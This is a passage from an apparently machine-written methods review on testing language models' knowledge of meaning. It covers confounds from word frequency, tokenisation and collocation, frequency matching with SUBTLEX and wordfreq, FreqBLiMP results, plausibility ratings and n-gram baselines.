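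Pairs whose negative adjective is more common than the positive one would be especially useful, because frequency would then predict the opposite difference at the first adjective. The materials probably contain a few such pairs, since "dextrous" is among their ten rarest words. But strict matching could leave only a few of the 59 opaque pairs, too few to detect a small effect, so a researcher would probably have to write new ones.

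This explanation might still oversimplify how frequency relates to meaning. Hénot-Mortier raises the possibility that people use negative adjectives less often for the same reasons that they avoid "not short". If so, matching for frequency also removes part of what the linguistic theory is meant to explain.

Word frequency can also produce apparent effects of meaning in other tests. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) examined the finding that words in novel metaphors have higher surprisal. They used eight sizes of the Pythia models and 154 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Word frequency predicted human ratings of novelty better than surprisal did. The link between surprisal and novelty peaked early in training and then weakened, and the link between surprisal and frequency strengthened around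 the same time. Where checkpoints are available, comparing them gives researchers another way to check whether an effect follows frequency.

### Words split into several tokens

GPT-2's tokeniser builds its vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Common words usually end up as one token, while rare words are often split into several. Researchers usually calculate a word's surprisal by adding up the surprisals of its tokens.

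The way a word is divided into tokens affects its probability, although in theory it should not. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compares strings that just made it into a tokeniser's vocabulary with similar strings that just missed the cut-off. In a small model, having its own token made a string up to 17 times more probable. That is a difference of about 4 bits, more than the 3.32 bits in a full Zipf point.

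In the antonym study, negative adjectives had more tokens than positive ones, but this difference was due to the transparent pairs. In GPT-2, the surprisal difference between the two versions was slightly larger when their token counts differed more. Tokenisation may therefore contribute to GPT-2's larger effect for transparent pairs, but it is a poor explanation for the effect in opaque pairs.

The theory attributes the larger effect to a visible negation, so Hénot-Mortier also checked whether the tokenisers separated the negative prefix from the rest of the word. GPT-2's tokeniser did so for only 21% of the transparent negative adjectives, and BERT's for 60%. Without that separation, a model can still learn that "unkind" is the opposite of "kind", but the prefix is not directly available in its input.

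The usual way to score a sentence with a model like BERT is to hide one token at a time and add up the surprisals. If a word has several tokens, its other pieces stay visible and make the hidden one too easy to guess. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrected for this by also hiding the later tokens of the same word. They found that the scoring method affects results even on tightly controlled minimal pairs. The usual method could make split words such as "unkind" look too predictable, which would push results in the same direction as BERT's preference for negative adjectives.

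### Biases that hide an effect of meaning

A model's preference for particular words can also lower its score and hide an ability. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, which tests models on the English comparative correlative ("the more …, the more …"). A typical item begins with "The stronger you are, the faster you are", followed by a matching sentence with "weaker" and "slower". After a sentence saying that Terry is stronger than John, the model has to fill the gap in "Therefore, Terry is ___ than John."

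They compared the probabilities of "faster" and "slower" in the gap. The sentence about being weaker and slower doesn't change the right answer, but it puts both candidates in the text. They generated 144,800 sentences from 20 adjectives, their opposites and 33 names, and used them to test eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families.

They made three changes to the items to look for biases:

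- For recency, they swapped the opening two sentences, which puts the right answer closer to the gap than the wrong one.
- For vocabulary, they swapped "faster" and "slower" in the premises. Stronger people are now slower, so "slower" is the right answer.
- For names, they swapped Terry and John.

The results for four of the models show how different the biases were:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, right answer more recent | Items that switched between right and wrong after the vocabulary swap | The same after the name swap |
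|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 36.9% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 2.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7% | 68.0% | 79.5% | 4.3% |
| DeBERTa-base | 49.7% | 49.8% | 99.7% | 1.1% |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47.3% | 48.7% | 82.1% | 1.1% |

BERT-large often chose whichever adjective was closer to the gap. DeBERTa-base almost always kept the same adjective when the premises changed. A model that always prefers "faster" to "slower" gets one version of each item right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50% and every item switches between right and wrong. Names made little difference to any model.

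Weissweiler and colleagues tried to correct for these preferences by dividing each adjective's probability by its average probability in contexts without the crucial information. For one correction, they removed both "the more …, the more …" sentences. For another, they asked about two people whom the premises didn't mention, and for a third, they compared Terry and John on an unrelated adjective. No correction worked consistently, and the researchers concluded that the models did not perform clearly above chance.

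That conclusion seems too strong for RoBERTa-large. With the unrelated-adjective correction, its accuracy was 70% on the original items, 78% after the recency swap and 69% after the vocabulary swap. About 57% of items still switched between right and wrong after the vocabulary swap, which implies that the model got both versions right in about 41% of cases and both wrong in about 2%. A model that always preferred the same adjective would never get both versions right, so RoBERTa-large's choices depended on the premises.

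This was the best result from 24 combinations of model and correction, and it rests on only 20 adjectives, so it would need confirmation on new items. It also has a simpler explanation than understanding, because "faster" came shortly after "stronger" in the premises and a model could copy the comparative that had followed "stronger". A better item would end with "Terry is weaker than John. Therefore, John is ___ than Terry", because copying the word that had followed "weaker" would give the wrong answer.

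### Later tests of the construction

The models in the 2022 study are long out of date. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) criticises the study for using small models and artificial sentences, and for not checking that people could understand those sentences.

Some later work tests models on the form of the construction rather than the inference. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, hid the comparative words in 54 real examples and looked at what RoBERTa predicted in their place. In 98 of 99 positions, at least 99% of the most probable candidates were comparatives. RoBERTa therefore predicts the right kind of word, but it could do this without being able to infer that Terry is faster than John.

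*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a statement follows from a sentence, using real examples such as "The more I studied, the less I understood." GPT-4o scored at least 88% on each of eight constructions, though the comparative correlative, the construction in that example, was among its two weakest.

The researchers then tested sentences that have the same form as a familiar construction but a different meaning. In "He hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat, but in "I bought the apples fresh", the buying doesn't make the apples fresh. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 58% on these look-alikes, compared with 83% for a human annotator. The comparative correlative has no such look-alike, so the researchers could not check GPT-4o's high score on it this way.

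The closest later test is *CxMP*, by Oba and Sugawara (2026). In one of its templates, the model reads that the harder you work, the stronger you become, and that one person works harder than another. It is then scored on whether it identifies which of them becomes stronger. When people checked 112 comparative-correlative items like these, the majority answer was right every time. Only the larger Pythia models improved substantially on this construction. Training Llama 3.1 to follow instructions lowered its score. GPT-5 accurately interpreted most of the nine constructions in the test.

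The answer is a name, so a preference for one adjective can't determine it. Oba and Sugawara also swapped the names to detect simple strategies, but in both of their templates for this construction, the right answer is the first name both before and after the swap. A model that always chose the first name would score 100%. They also report no run without the opening sentence, although "Anna works harder than Beth" may be enough to suggest that Anna becomes stronger.

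Tests of related constructions come closer to excluding such background knowledge. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tests constructions such as "let alone", which rank two things on a scale, with both plausible and implausible follow-up sentences. Performance on the two kinds of follow-up was moderately correlated over the course of Pythia-12b's training. This suggests that the model learned something about the construction itself, not just which rankings are plausible.

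### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that use scores the researcher already has:

1. Plot the average surprisal difference at every word. In a left-to-right model, a difference before the critical word cannot come from an inference that depends on that word. If most of the effect arises there, the sentence total is not evidence for the inference.
2. At each word where a difference arises, check whether it grows with the frequency gap within the pair. Then repeat the comparison on pairs with little or no gap.
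3. Do the same with token counts, and repeat the analysis on words that are single tokens in the model under test. Each model family needs its own count because tokenisers differ.
4. Remove the premise that the answer should depend on and run the model again. If the preference stays the same, the premise did not produce it.

The last check matters even when a model answers freely instead of choosing between two words. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the plain question correctly, they repeated that answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

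The models also tended to give the same answer to many negated questions, and they changed their original answer much less often when it was already that common answer. For example, if a model answers "Paris" whenever it is asked to name a city that is not the capital of a given country, it will be right for every country except France, whether or not it uses the country's name. A researcher can detect this by recording the most common answer to negated questions and separately scoring the items where that answer is wrong.

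In the antonym test, the negation is the premise to remove. A researcher can compare the surprisal of "short" after "He is not tall. She too is" with its surprisal after "He is tall. She too is". The same comparison can be made for "tall" after "not short" and "short". Each comparison scores the same word twice, so the word's frequency cancels out. If the model draws the inference, "not" should lower the surprisal of "short" more than that of "tall".

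## Matching conditions for word frequency

If a test scores the same word in both conditions, as with "short" after "tall" and after "not tall", the word's frequency cancels out. Many tests need a different word in each condition, so the researcher has to find words that are about equally common. This requires choosing a source of frequencies, deciding what counts as the same word, setting a tolerance for differences in frequency, and checking that the chosen words match.

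### Sources of word frequencies

Researchers usually take word frequencies from a general word list. For British English, *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) provides counts from 201.7 million words of BBC subtitles and introduces the Zipf scale. White and Arase used wordfreq, a software library that covers over 40 languages and draws on Wikipedia, news, books, social media and web text.

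A frequency list is quick to use and gives every model the same values, but it only approximates the word frequencies in a particular model's training data. This seems good enough for broad frequency ranges. In every base model that White and Arase tested, sentences became less probable as the Zipf values of their words fell, with rank correlations of at least 0.979. It is less certain that a list is accurate enough for matching single words. The subtitle frequencies had a correlation of 0.90 with those from the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly written text, so two words that match in one list may differ in another.

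Lists also contain some traps:

- **Spelling.** "Makeup" occurs 308 times in the subtitles, which makes it look fairly rare, but "make-up" and "make up" occur 8,998 times.
- **Regional use.** "Pants" and "biscuits" have different meanings in Britain and the United States.
- **Age.** The data in wordfreq stop at about 2021, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Its creator stopped updating it because generative AI had "polluted" the data, as reported in Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. Words that have become common since then will look too rare.
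- **Missing words.** An older version of the wordfreq documentation on PyPI gives 1.0 as the lowest Zipf value in its large lists and 0 as the value for any word not listed. A zero therefore means that the frequency is unknown.

Van Heuven and colleagues handle missing words by adding one to every count:

Zipf = log₁₀((count + 1) / (corpus size + number of different words)) + 3

Both quantities in the denominator are in millions. The value for a word that never occurs depends mainly on the size of the corpus. It is 0.70 in the full set of subtitles and 2.23 in the much smaller set from programmes for preschool children.

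The alternative is to count words in the model's own training text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) did this for small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. For larger open collections, the search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) covers 5 trillion tokens and can count a string of words in a fraction of a second.

Training counts measure exposure directly, but they are available only for models with public training data. For other models, a researcher can estimate frequencies from the model itself, as Hopton and colleagues did with mGPT. When a researcher compares models, matching training counts does not ensure that the models handle a word equally well. Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words generally handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had occurred equally often in both training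 sets.

### Inflected forms, lemmas and homonyms

A lemma is a word together with its inflected forms. In the BBC subtitles, "finalises" occurs only 10 times, but the lemma "finalise" occurs 466 times. Whether "finalises" counts as rare depends on why the researcher is matching conditions for frequency.

A word's surprisal depends partly on the frequency of the exact form the model has to predict, so White and Arase checked the frequency of each inflected form. The lemma's frequency is a better guide to whether the model has had a chance to learn what the word means. Algayres and colleagues grouped words into ranges by the frequency of the form, but dropped any word whose total frequency across inflections exceeded the top of its range, which removes rare forms of common words. A test of meaning should ideally match words on both form frequency and lemma frequency.

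Homonyms can make either kind of count misleading. "Finance" occurs 5,217 times in the subtitles: 3,364 times as a noun, 1,225 times in names and 628 times as a verb. A verb matched to this total will be about eight times as common as the verb "finance", a gap of 0.9 Zipf points. Separate counts for nouns and verbs reduce the problem, although the software that labels the words makes mistakes, such as classifying "horsefly" as an adverb. Separate counts don't help when two senses are both nouns, as with "bat". It is usually safer to avoid words with a second common use.

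### How close the match should be

A tolerance for frequency differences is easier to judge in bits. If the context offsets none of the frequency difference, a gap of 0.1 Zipf points changes surprisal by a third of a bit, a gap of 0.3 points (a factor of two) by 1 bit, and a gap of one point by 3.32 bits. A researcher who expects meaning to change surprisal by 2 bits therefore can't allow gaps of a whole point.

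The critical words should match in frequency within each pair, not only on average. Suppose a model's sensitivity to meaning always adds 2 bits in favour of the plausible sentence. In half the pairs, the plausible sentence's critical word is one Zipf point (3.3 bits) more common than its counterpart, and in the other half it is one point rarer. The average frequencies are identical, but the model favours the plausible sentence by 5.3 bits in the first half and the implausible one by 1.3 bits in the second. It therefore scores 50% and appears to be guessing.

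Algayres and colleagues combined frequency matching with a swap. They took two sensible sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and exchanged their nouns to make two senseless ones. Both nouns came from the same frequency range, and each range except the top one spanned a factor of two. Even if the nouns are badly matched, each occurs once in the sensible pair and once in the senseless pair, so its frequency term cancels when a researcher subtracts the total score of the senseless sentences from that of the sensible ones.

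The cancellation was useful in their test of inflections, where the two forms of a word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", often differ in frequency. Accuracy rose steadily with word frequency when the test used sets of four sentences. With ordinary pairs, this relationship was much weaker for the smaller training set and disappeared for the larger one. The swap doesn't remove the effects of collocation or relatedness, since "cat" is still more closely associated with "sleeping" than "boat" is.

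### Checking the result

Researchers often report that two sets of words "did not differ in frequency (p > 0.05)". This doesn't show that the sets match, as Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) explain in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*. A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, such as all animate and all inanimate nouns. The researcher only needs to compare the words in the study, and their frequencies are already known.

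The test can also miss a difference that matters. With 20 words in each condition, mean Zipf values of 4.0 and 3.6, and a standard deviation of 0.8 in both, the p-value is about 0.12. The difference is not significant, but it could add 1.3 bits to the average surprisal of the rarer set. With thousands of words, a trivial difference would be significant.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence that their conditions match. Sassenhagen and Alday examined 86 articles in *Brain & Language* that described known properties of their materials or participants. They found that 58 ran significance tests on these properties, and 47 of those took a non-significant result as evidence of a match. They recommend reporting means, standard deviations and standardised differences instead. For minimal pairs, the most useful addition is the distribution of frequency differences within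 pairs, including how many pairs have the more frequent word in each condition.

### FreqBLiMP: the same contrasts with rarer words

White and Arase started from BLiMP, a widely used set of 67 types of minimal pair that a program generates from templates. They added words from dictionary databases to its vocabulary and labelled each word with the properties that the templates need, such as whether a noun is animate or a verb takes an object. They then generated 1,000 pairs of each type in each of three frequency ranges, with Zipf values of 3.5–5.5 for common words, 2.4–3.2 for rare words and 1.2–2.2 for very rare words. They changed only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and left names and function words as they were.

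This design matches frequency ranges rather than individual pairs, so two common verbs in the same pair can differ by up to two Zipf points, or 6.6 bits. Such matching may be acceptable for measuring how accuracy changes between ranges, but it is too loose for a test that depends on small differences between two words.

The average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. The gap between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences hardly changed, at 2.70 for common words and 2.62 for very rare ones. This is why overall accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. But the average conceals large differences between types:

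| Contrast, with an example | Accuracy from sentence probability, common → very rare | Accuracy from a yes/no question, common → very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: "These enterprisers were lugged/lolled by the gasman" | 80.4% → 65.8% | 91.4% → 76.2% |
| Gender: "Every opa isn't slicing himself/itself" | 97.4% → 90.1% | 97.9% → 89.4% |
| Animacy: "This shamash/Every epigraph exhorts the chartists" | 70.9% → 63.7% | 82.2% → 76.8% |
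| Omitted object: "Shysters thieve/chasten" | 67.3% → 64.6% | 87.0% → 72.6% |
| Agreement past another noun: "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes/chafe" | 66.3% → 74.7% | 82.3% → 87.3% |

In the first four contrasts, the right answer depends on a fact about a particular word, for example that "loll" takes no object or that an "opa" is a grandfather. A model trained on few examples of the word may not have learned this fact. In the last contrast, the word endings are enough to determine the right answer.

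Accuracy on that contrast rose, probably because rare words removed misleading collocations. In a sentence that begins "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb. The corresponding sequence in the very rare version, "zombis have", is much less familiar.

The scoring method also changed the result. With sentence probability, the models seemed to handle omitted objects about equally well at all frequencies, but they were not very accurate even with common words. When White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", accuracy on common words was much higher than with sentence probability, but it dropped by 14 points for very rare words.

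The question worked better than sentence probability for some models and worse for others. The smallest Gemma 4 base model averaged 52.9% with the question, close to guessing, and 77.3% with sentence probability. For the version of Gemma 4 31B trained to follow instructions, the question raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 88.3%. A third readout, which put the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and scored the whole text, raised the base models' average from 76.8% to 79.7% and reduced the average drop in accuracy from 1.5 to 0.8 points.

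### When the vocabulary is too small

For some grammatical contrasts, only a few words are suitable. "All girls are tedious to treasure" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "supposed" is not, because the girls would then be doing the treasuring and "treasure" would lack an object. Many adjectives behave like "tedious", but few behave like "supposed", and most of those are common. When fewer than ten suitable words fell within a frequency range, White and Arase added the nearest ones outside that range to reach ten, and they published how often this happened.

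Two of their types contrast these adjectives in opposite directions, which makes the effect of poor matching visible:

| Correct kind of adjective | Correct adjectives within the rare range | Incorrect adjectives within the rare range | Accuracy from sentence probability, common → rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "tedious" | 100% | 10.7% | 46.8% → 27.3% |
| Like "supposed" | 11.2% | 100% | 77.5% → 90.4% |

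Accuracy fell by almost 20 points where the correct adjective became rarer than the incorrect one, and rose by 13 points where the incorrect adjective became rarer. Average accuracy across the two types fell only from 62% to 59%. Most of the apparent change therefore probably comes from the frequency gap within the pairs, and combining the two types removes much of it, as a swap does. White and Arase advise caution with these types for the same reason.

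A test of meaning can easily run short of frequency-matched words, since the vocabulary for a particular contrast may be small. In that case, it is better to report fewer pairs, or to build pairs whose frequency gaps run in both directions and analyse the directions separately, than to relax the matching tolerance without saying so.

### What else changes when words become rare

Using rare words removes familiar phrases that a model might otherwise rely on. White and Arase extracted pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of the pairs never occurred in the corpus, compared with 17.7% in the common range and 86.3% in the very rare range.

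Accuracy fell by 3.7 points from the original BLiMP to the very rare range. Within each type and range, it was 2.2 points higher for the quarter of items with the most familiar word pairs than for the quarter with the least familiar. So collocation has a small effect on these tests of grammar.

Plausibility fell too. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, from 12 types in the original BLiMP and the three new ranges. They chose the correct sentence or answered that they could not decide, and rated how natural the correct sentence was on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the types were ones in which the models got worse with rarer words. These are the results for those eight:

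| | Common words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the judge decided | 97.7% | 87.7% |
| Could not decide | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| Unknown words given as the reason for not deciding | 1.8% | 53.8% |
| Average naturalness | 3.28 | 2.27 |

Only about 59% of the judgements on very rare items were both decided and correct. In three types where the models' accuracy was stable, the judges were right about 98% of the time in every range, although they found the sentences just as unnatural, so low naturalness alone doesn't explain the errors.

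Some of the models' errors may come from faulty or unclear items. On the pairs from the eight declining types, accuracy with the yes/no question fell by 6.7 points from the common range to the very rare range. It fell by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two judges had chosen the intended sentence. The comparison is rough because the ranges contain different sentences and the filter removed more items from some ranges than from others.

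Rare words are also split into more tokens. The grammatical sentences averaged about 9.7 tokens in the common range and 14.0 in the very rare range, with almost the same number of words. The extra tokens don't explain the fall in accuracy. When White and Arase compared only pairs of similar token length, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points instead of 1.5, although this comparison excluded the two-thirds of pairs that had no match.

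These side effects are a bigger problem in tests of meaning. People can't rate the plausibility of events described in words they don't know. A rare word can also obscure the contrast being tested. If the judges don't know that a "shamash" is a person, and the model doesn't represent it as one, a sentence about a shamash no longer tests animacy.

### From grammar to meaning

FreqBLiMP mainly tests grammar, so its small overall loss doesn't show that tests of meaning are equally robust. The two sentences in a grammar pair usually contain nearly the same words, and the evidence for which one is grammatical is often a common ending such as "-s". In a test of meaning, the model has to know what the rare word means. FreqBLiMP's methods apply to tests of meaning better than its result does. They include separate frequency ranges, a record of words outside their range, a "can't decide" option for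 judges and a count of unfamiliar word pairs.

Algayres and colleagues compared how word frequency affects tests of meaning and grammar in eight architectures, each trained on 10 million and on 100 million words. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the test sentences. In the noun and verb swaps that test meaning, average accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest. In tests of agreement, such as "The strategist analyzes", it fell by 13 points in the models trained on 10 million words and 8 points in those trained on 100 million. Part of the difference between the meaning and agreement results may reflect the range of words tested, since the agreement tests also included forms that never occurred in training.

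These models are tiny compared with current ones, and the rarest words in the meaning test had appeared only once in their training text. The size of the loss may differ in larger models, but the difference between meaning and agreement probably has a general cause. Algayres and colleagues also trained models that read text one character at a time, which makes endings such as "-s" and "-ed" easy to isolate. On very rare words, these models lost little accuracy in the tests of grammar but a lot in the test of meaning.

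Models make some of the errors because they don't know the words. When the researchers put a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence, average accuracy on the rarest words rose by about 5 points. A researcher can use the same check to see whether a model fails because it doesn't know the word or because it is insensitive to the contrast.

An earlier study seems to suggest that frequency hardly matters. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested hundreds of nouns in BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL on ten tasks involving agreement and reflexive pronouns. Some nouns were consistently harder than others, even across models. Noun frequency ranged over more than four orders of magnitude but explained no more than 0.1% of this variation.

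In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) found that verb frequency strongly affected BERT's choice between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They tested it on sentences that were grammatical but often meaningless. BERT made errors in 2.2% of cases when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and in 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. "Combats" is a hard case because "combat", which is also a noun, was 102 times as common in the training text. Retraining the model with altered frequencies confirmed that frequency was a cause of the errors.

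The designs of the two studies help explain the different results. Yu and colleagues varied the frequency of a noun that was the same in both sentences of a pair. They also averaged over two comparisons, "The horse walks" against "The horse walk" and "The horses walk" against "The horses walks", so each verb form was correct once and incorrect once. In Wei and colleagues' study, the two candidate words for the critical position differed in frequency, and the design did not offset the difference. This second result is more relevant to word-swap tests of meaning, where the critical word also changes.

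### Invented words

An invented word has no frequency, collocations or typical events, so two invented words start out equal, but the model has to learn what they mean from the test itself. Yu and colleagues added "wug" as a singular noun and "wuz" as a plural, and trained BERT and GPT-2 on five sentences containing the new word. After training on sentences such as "The wug is" followed by an adjective, the models handled agreement about as well as they did for real nouns. Training on sentences that only implied a singular through their meaning, such as "The wug worked all alone", did not work consistently.

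Current models can learn a new word from the prompt, without further training. Algayres and colleagues used this ability to check their items. They told Llama 3.1 405B that "blick" was a new word, gave it a training sentence in which "blick" replaced the rare word, and asked which of two new sentences used it correctly. After "The blick slept peacefully on the windowsill", the right choice is "The blick is sleeping on the mat", not "The blick is sailing on the sea". They kept a set of sentences only if the model answered correctly for both rare words and with the two options in both orders.

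This example also shows that invented words don't remove every confound. "Slept" and "sleeping" are forms of the same verb, so a model can choose the right sentence by matching them, without using the meaning of "blick". Misra and colleagues added their distractor to block a similar shortcut, from "robin" to "fly". Spelling can also matter, because a tokeniser may split an invented word into pieces that resemble real words. Linguists have used "wug" in experiments for decades, so it may already appear in a model's training data.

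A researcher can control for spelling by inventing two words with the same number of tokens and swapping their meanings between items. In half the items, one word means a kind of cat and the other a kind of boat, and in the other half the meanings are reversed, so a preference for either word cancels out. To prevent word matching, the text that introduces the words should contain both of them but share no other content words with the test sentences. Even then, a definition such as "a kind of cat" gives the invented word the associations of "cat".

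## Separating plausibility and word association from the meaning under test

If a researcher matched "doctor", "medication" and "stamp" for frequency, the words would still differ in how well they complete "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The researcher would therefore need separate measures of plausibility, collocation strength and semantic relatedness.

### Rating plausibility

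Kauf and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible each sentence in their main set was, defining plausible as "likely to occur in the real world". They divided the sentences into 32 lists, each with only one version of every item, so most people judged "The nanny tutored the boy" without seeing its reversal.

For sentence pairs from an earlier study, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", people answered questions like "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" These questions are about the event alone, whereas a rating of a whole sentence can also reflect clumsy wording.

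Rules for excluding raters can influence the result too. Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people for the main set and kept 658. One rule removed anyone whose ratings of sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" differed by less than one point from their ratings of the reversed versions. This catches careless raters, but it also removes people who disagree with the researchers' labels, so the perfect human score on these pairs is partly a result of the rule. Screening raters with separate sentences would avoid the problem.

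Ratings also show how strong a test each pair provides. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings of the two versions differed by 0.78 on average for pairs like the teacher and the laptop, but by only 0.38 for pairs like the nanny and the boy. The models also did better on pairs with a larger difference. In a few pairs, the raters contradicted the label. For example, they found it slightly more plausible that a dentist assisted an orderly than that an orderly assisted a dentist, although the second version was labelled plausible. It makes sense to remove such pairs before scoring any model.

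### Counting word pairs and comparing vectors

Researchers measure collocation strength by counting how often two words occur together in a large body of text. The PMI of two words x and y is:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [count(x, y) × N / (count(x) × count(y))]

Here N is the total number of word pairs. The following counts are invented, for a text with 100 million verb–object pairs in which "won" occurs 10,000 times:

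| Object | Count of the object | Count with "won" | Probability after "won" | PMI with "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| award | 2,000 | 200 | 2% | 10.0 bits |
| battle | 5,000 | 400 | 4% | 9.6 bits |

As with "horse" and "llama", similar PMIs don't mean similar probabilities: "battle" is twice as likely after "won" because it is more common overall.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. Two words that occur ten times each and once together have a PMI of about 20 bits in this text, twice that of "won" and "award", even though the evidence is a single sentence. Requiring a minimum count prevents this.

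It also helps to count a word separately in each grammatical role. One of Kauf and colleagues' comparison models did this, so "cop" had a different score as the subject of "arrest" than as its object, whereas a count of nearby words would give both the same score.

For semantic relatedness, researchers usually compare word vectors. These are lists of numbers that a program derives from the contexts in which each word occurs, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

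similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how similar each critical word's vector was to the average vector of the words in its context, using two sets of ready-made vectors. With vectors trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, this similarity had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with the log frequency of the critical word. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was about 0.35. A researcher who uses the Common Crawl vectors may therefore mistake an effect of frequency for an effect of relatedness. Checking this correlation for the words in a test takes a few minutes.

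### Matching one property leaves the others free

Franzon, Rosàs Gómez and Wanner (2026), in *Light or Full Verb?*, tested whether models distinguish two uses of common verbs. In "make a decision", the noun carries most of the meaning, and linguists call "make" a light verb. In "make a cake", the verb has its full meaning. In the passives "a decision was made" and "a cake was made", the scored word is "made" both times, so its frequency cannot explain a difference in surprisal, and both events are plausible. "Made" and the other four English verbs still had lower surprisal in their light uses in all six models, by 1.9 to 2.7 bits on average.

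Collocation could produce this difference, since "decision" and "made" so often occur together. Franzon and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a graded expectation, not as evidence that models recognise light verbs independently of frequency. The nouns also differed in concreteness, averaging 3.0 on a five-point scale in the light uses and 4.8 in the full uses.

Relatedness can vary in the same way even when frequency is controlled. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, measured surprisal at a verb shared by both sentences in a pair. In one condition, they swapped two people's roles, as in "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". In another, they replaced a noun, so that an author had hired readers instead of an illustrator. Both changes make the event less plausible,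 but only the replacement changes which words come before the verb.

Replacing a noun had a larger effect than swapping the two nouns in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa models, and the smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to the swap. That model would have seemed to use the nouns' roles if it had been tested only with replacements, when it was probably responding to how well "illustrator" and "readers" go with "hired".

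### Short word sequences as a baseline

A two-word frequency model, or bigram model, predicts each word from the one before it, and a three-word model uses the preceding two. These models are simple enough to show what local word sequences can achieve on their own. For the last word of "The laptop bought the teacher", a three-word model calculates:

p(teacher | bought the) ≈ count("bought the teacher") / count("bought the")

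If the full sequence never occurs in the text, the count-based model can use a shorter one and apply a penalty. Ideally, the counts should come from the training data of the language model under test.

A three-word model predicts the last word of "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" from "by the" alone. If it assigns a higher probability to "doctor" than to "stamp" as often as a language model does, the test provides no evidence that the language model is sensitive to the meaning of "cure". This would show that short sequences are enough to pass, though not that the language model relies on them. If the three-word model fails and the language model passes, the language model must be using other information, but this could be just the relatedness of "doctor" and "disease". A score based on vector similarity is therefore a useful second baseline.

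A simple baseline can match a stronger model when the test sentences are not chosen to tell them apart. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Two-word and three-word models predicted the answers about as well as GPT-2 on 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, and the nine models tested did not differ significantly. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed. GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted human choices best on these pairs, and the two-word model did worst.

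A researcher can also use the baseline to improve a test of meaning, by running it on the draft items and adding pairs that it gets wrong. The baseline's low score on those pairs then results from the selection, but a high score for the language model is informative.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found that word frequency, sequences of up to five words and vector similarity together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that language models gave to words in natural sentences. Meaning could still account for more than the remaining 2%. In natural text, the word that makes sense is usually also related to its context and familiar in its sequence, so these measures capture much of what knowledge of meaning would predict. To separate their effects from those of meaning, a researcher needs sentences in which the word that makes sense is not the one these measures favour.

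### Possible events and likely events

The study by Kauf and colleagues is the usual starting point for tests of event knowledge. Its 1,215 sentence pairs consist of the 391 in the main set, the same 391 in the passive voice, 395 word-swap pairs such as "award" and "battle", and 38 more reordering pairs. The researchers tested five models, from BERT to MPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023, and compared them with simpler baselines. These are the results for two types of pair in the main set, both in the active voice:

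| | Possible or impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop") | Likely or unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy") |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 100% | 95% |
| Average of the five language models | 96% | 78% |
| Model built to judge how well nouns fit a verb's roles | 90% | chance |
| Small network trained on one million words | 80% | chance |
| Vector similarity to the typical object | 73% | 62% |
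| Association of the verb with its subject and object | 66% | chance |

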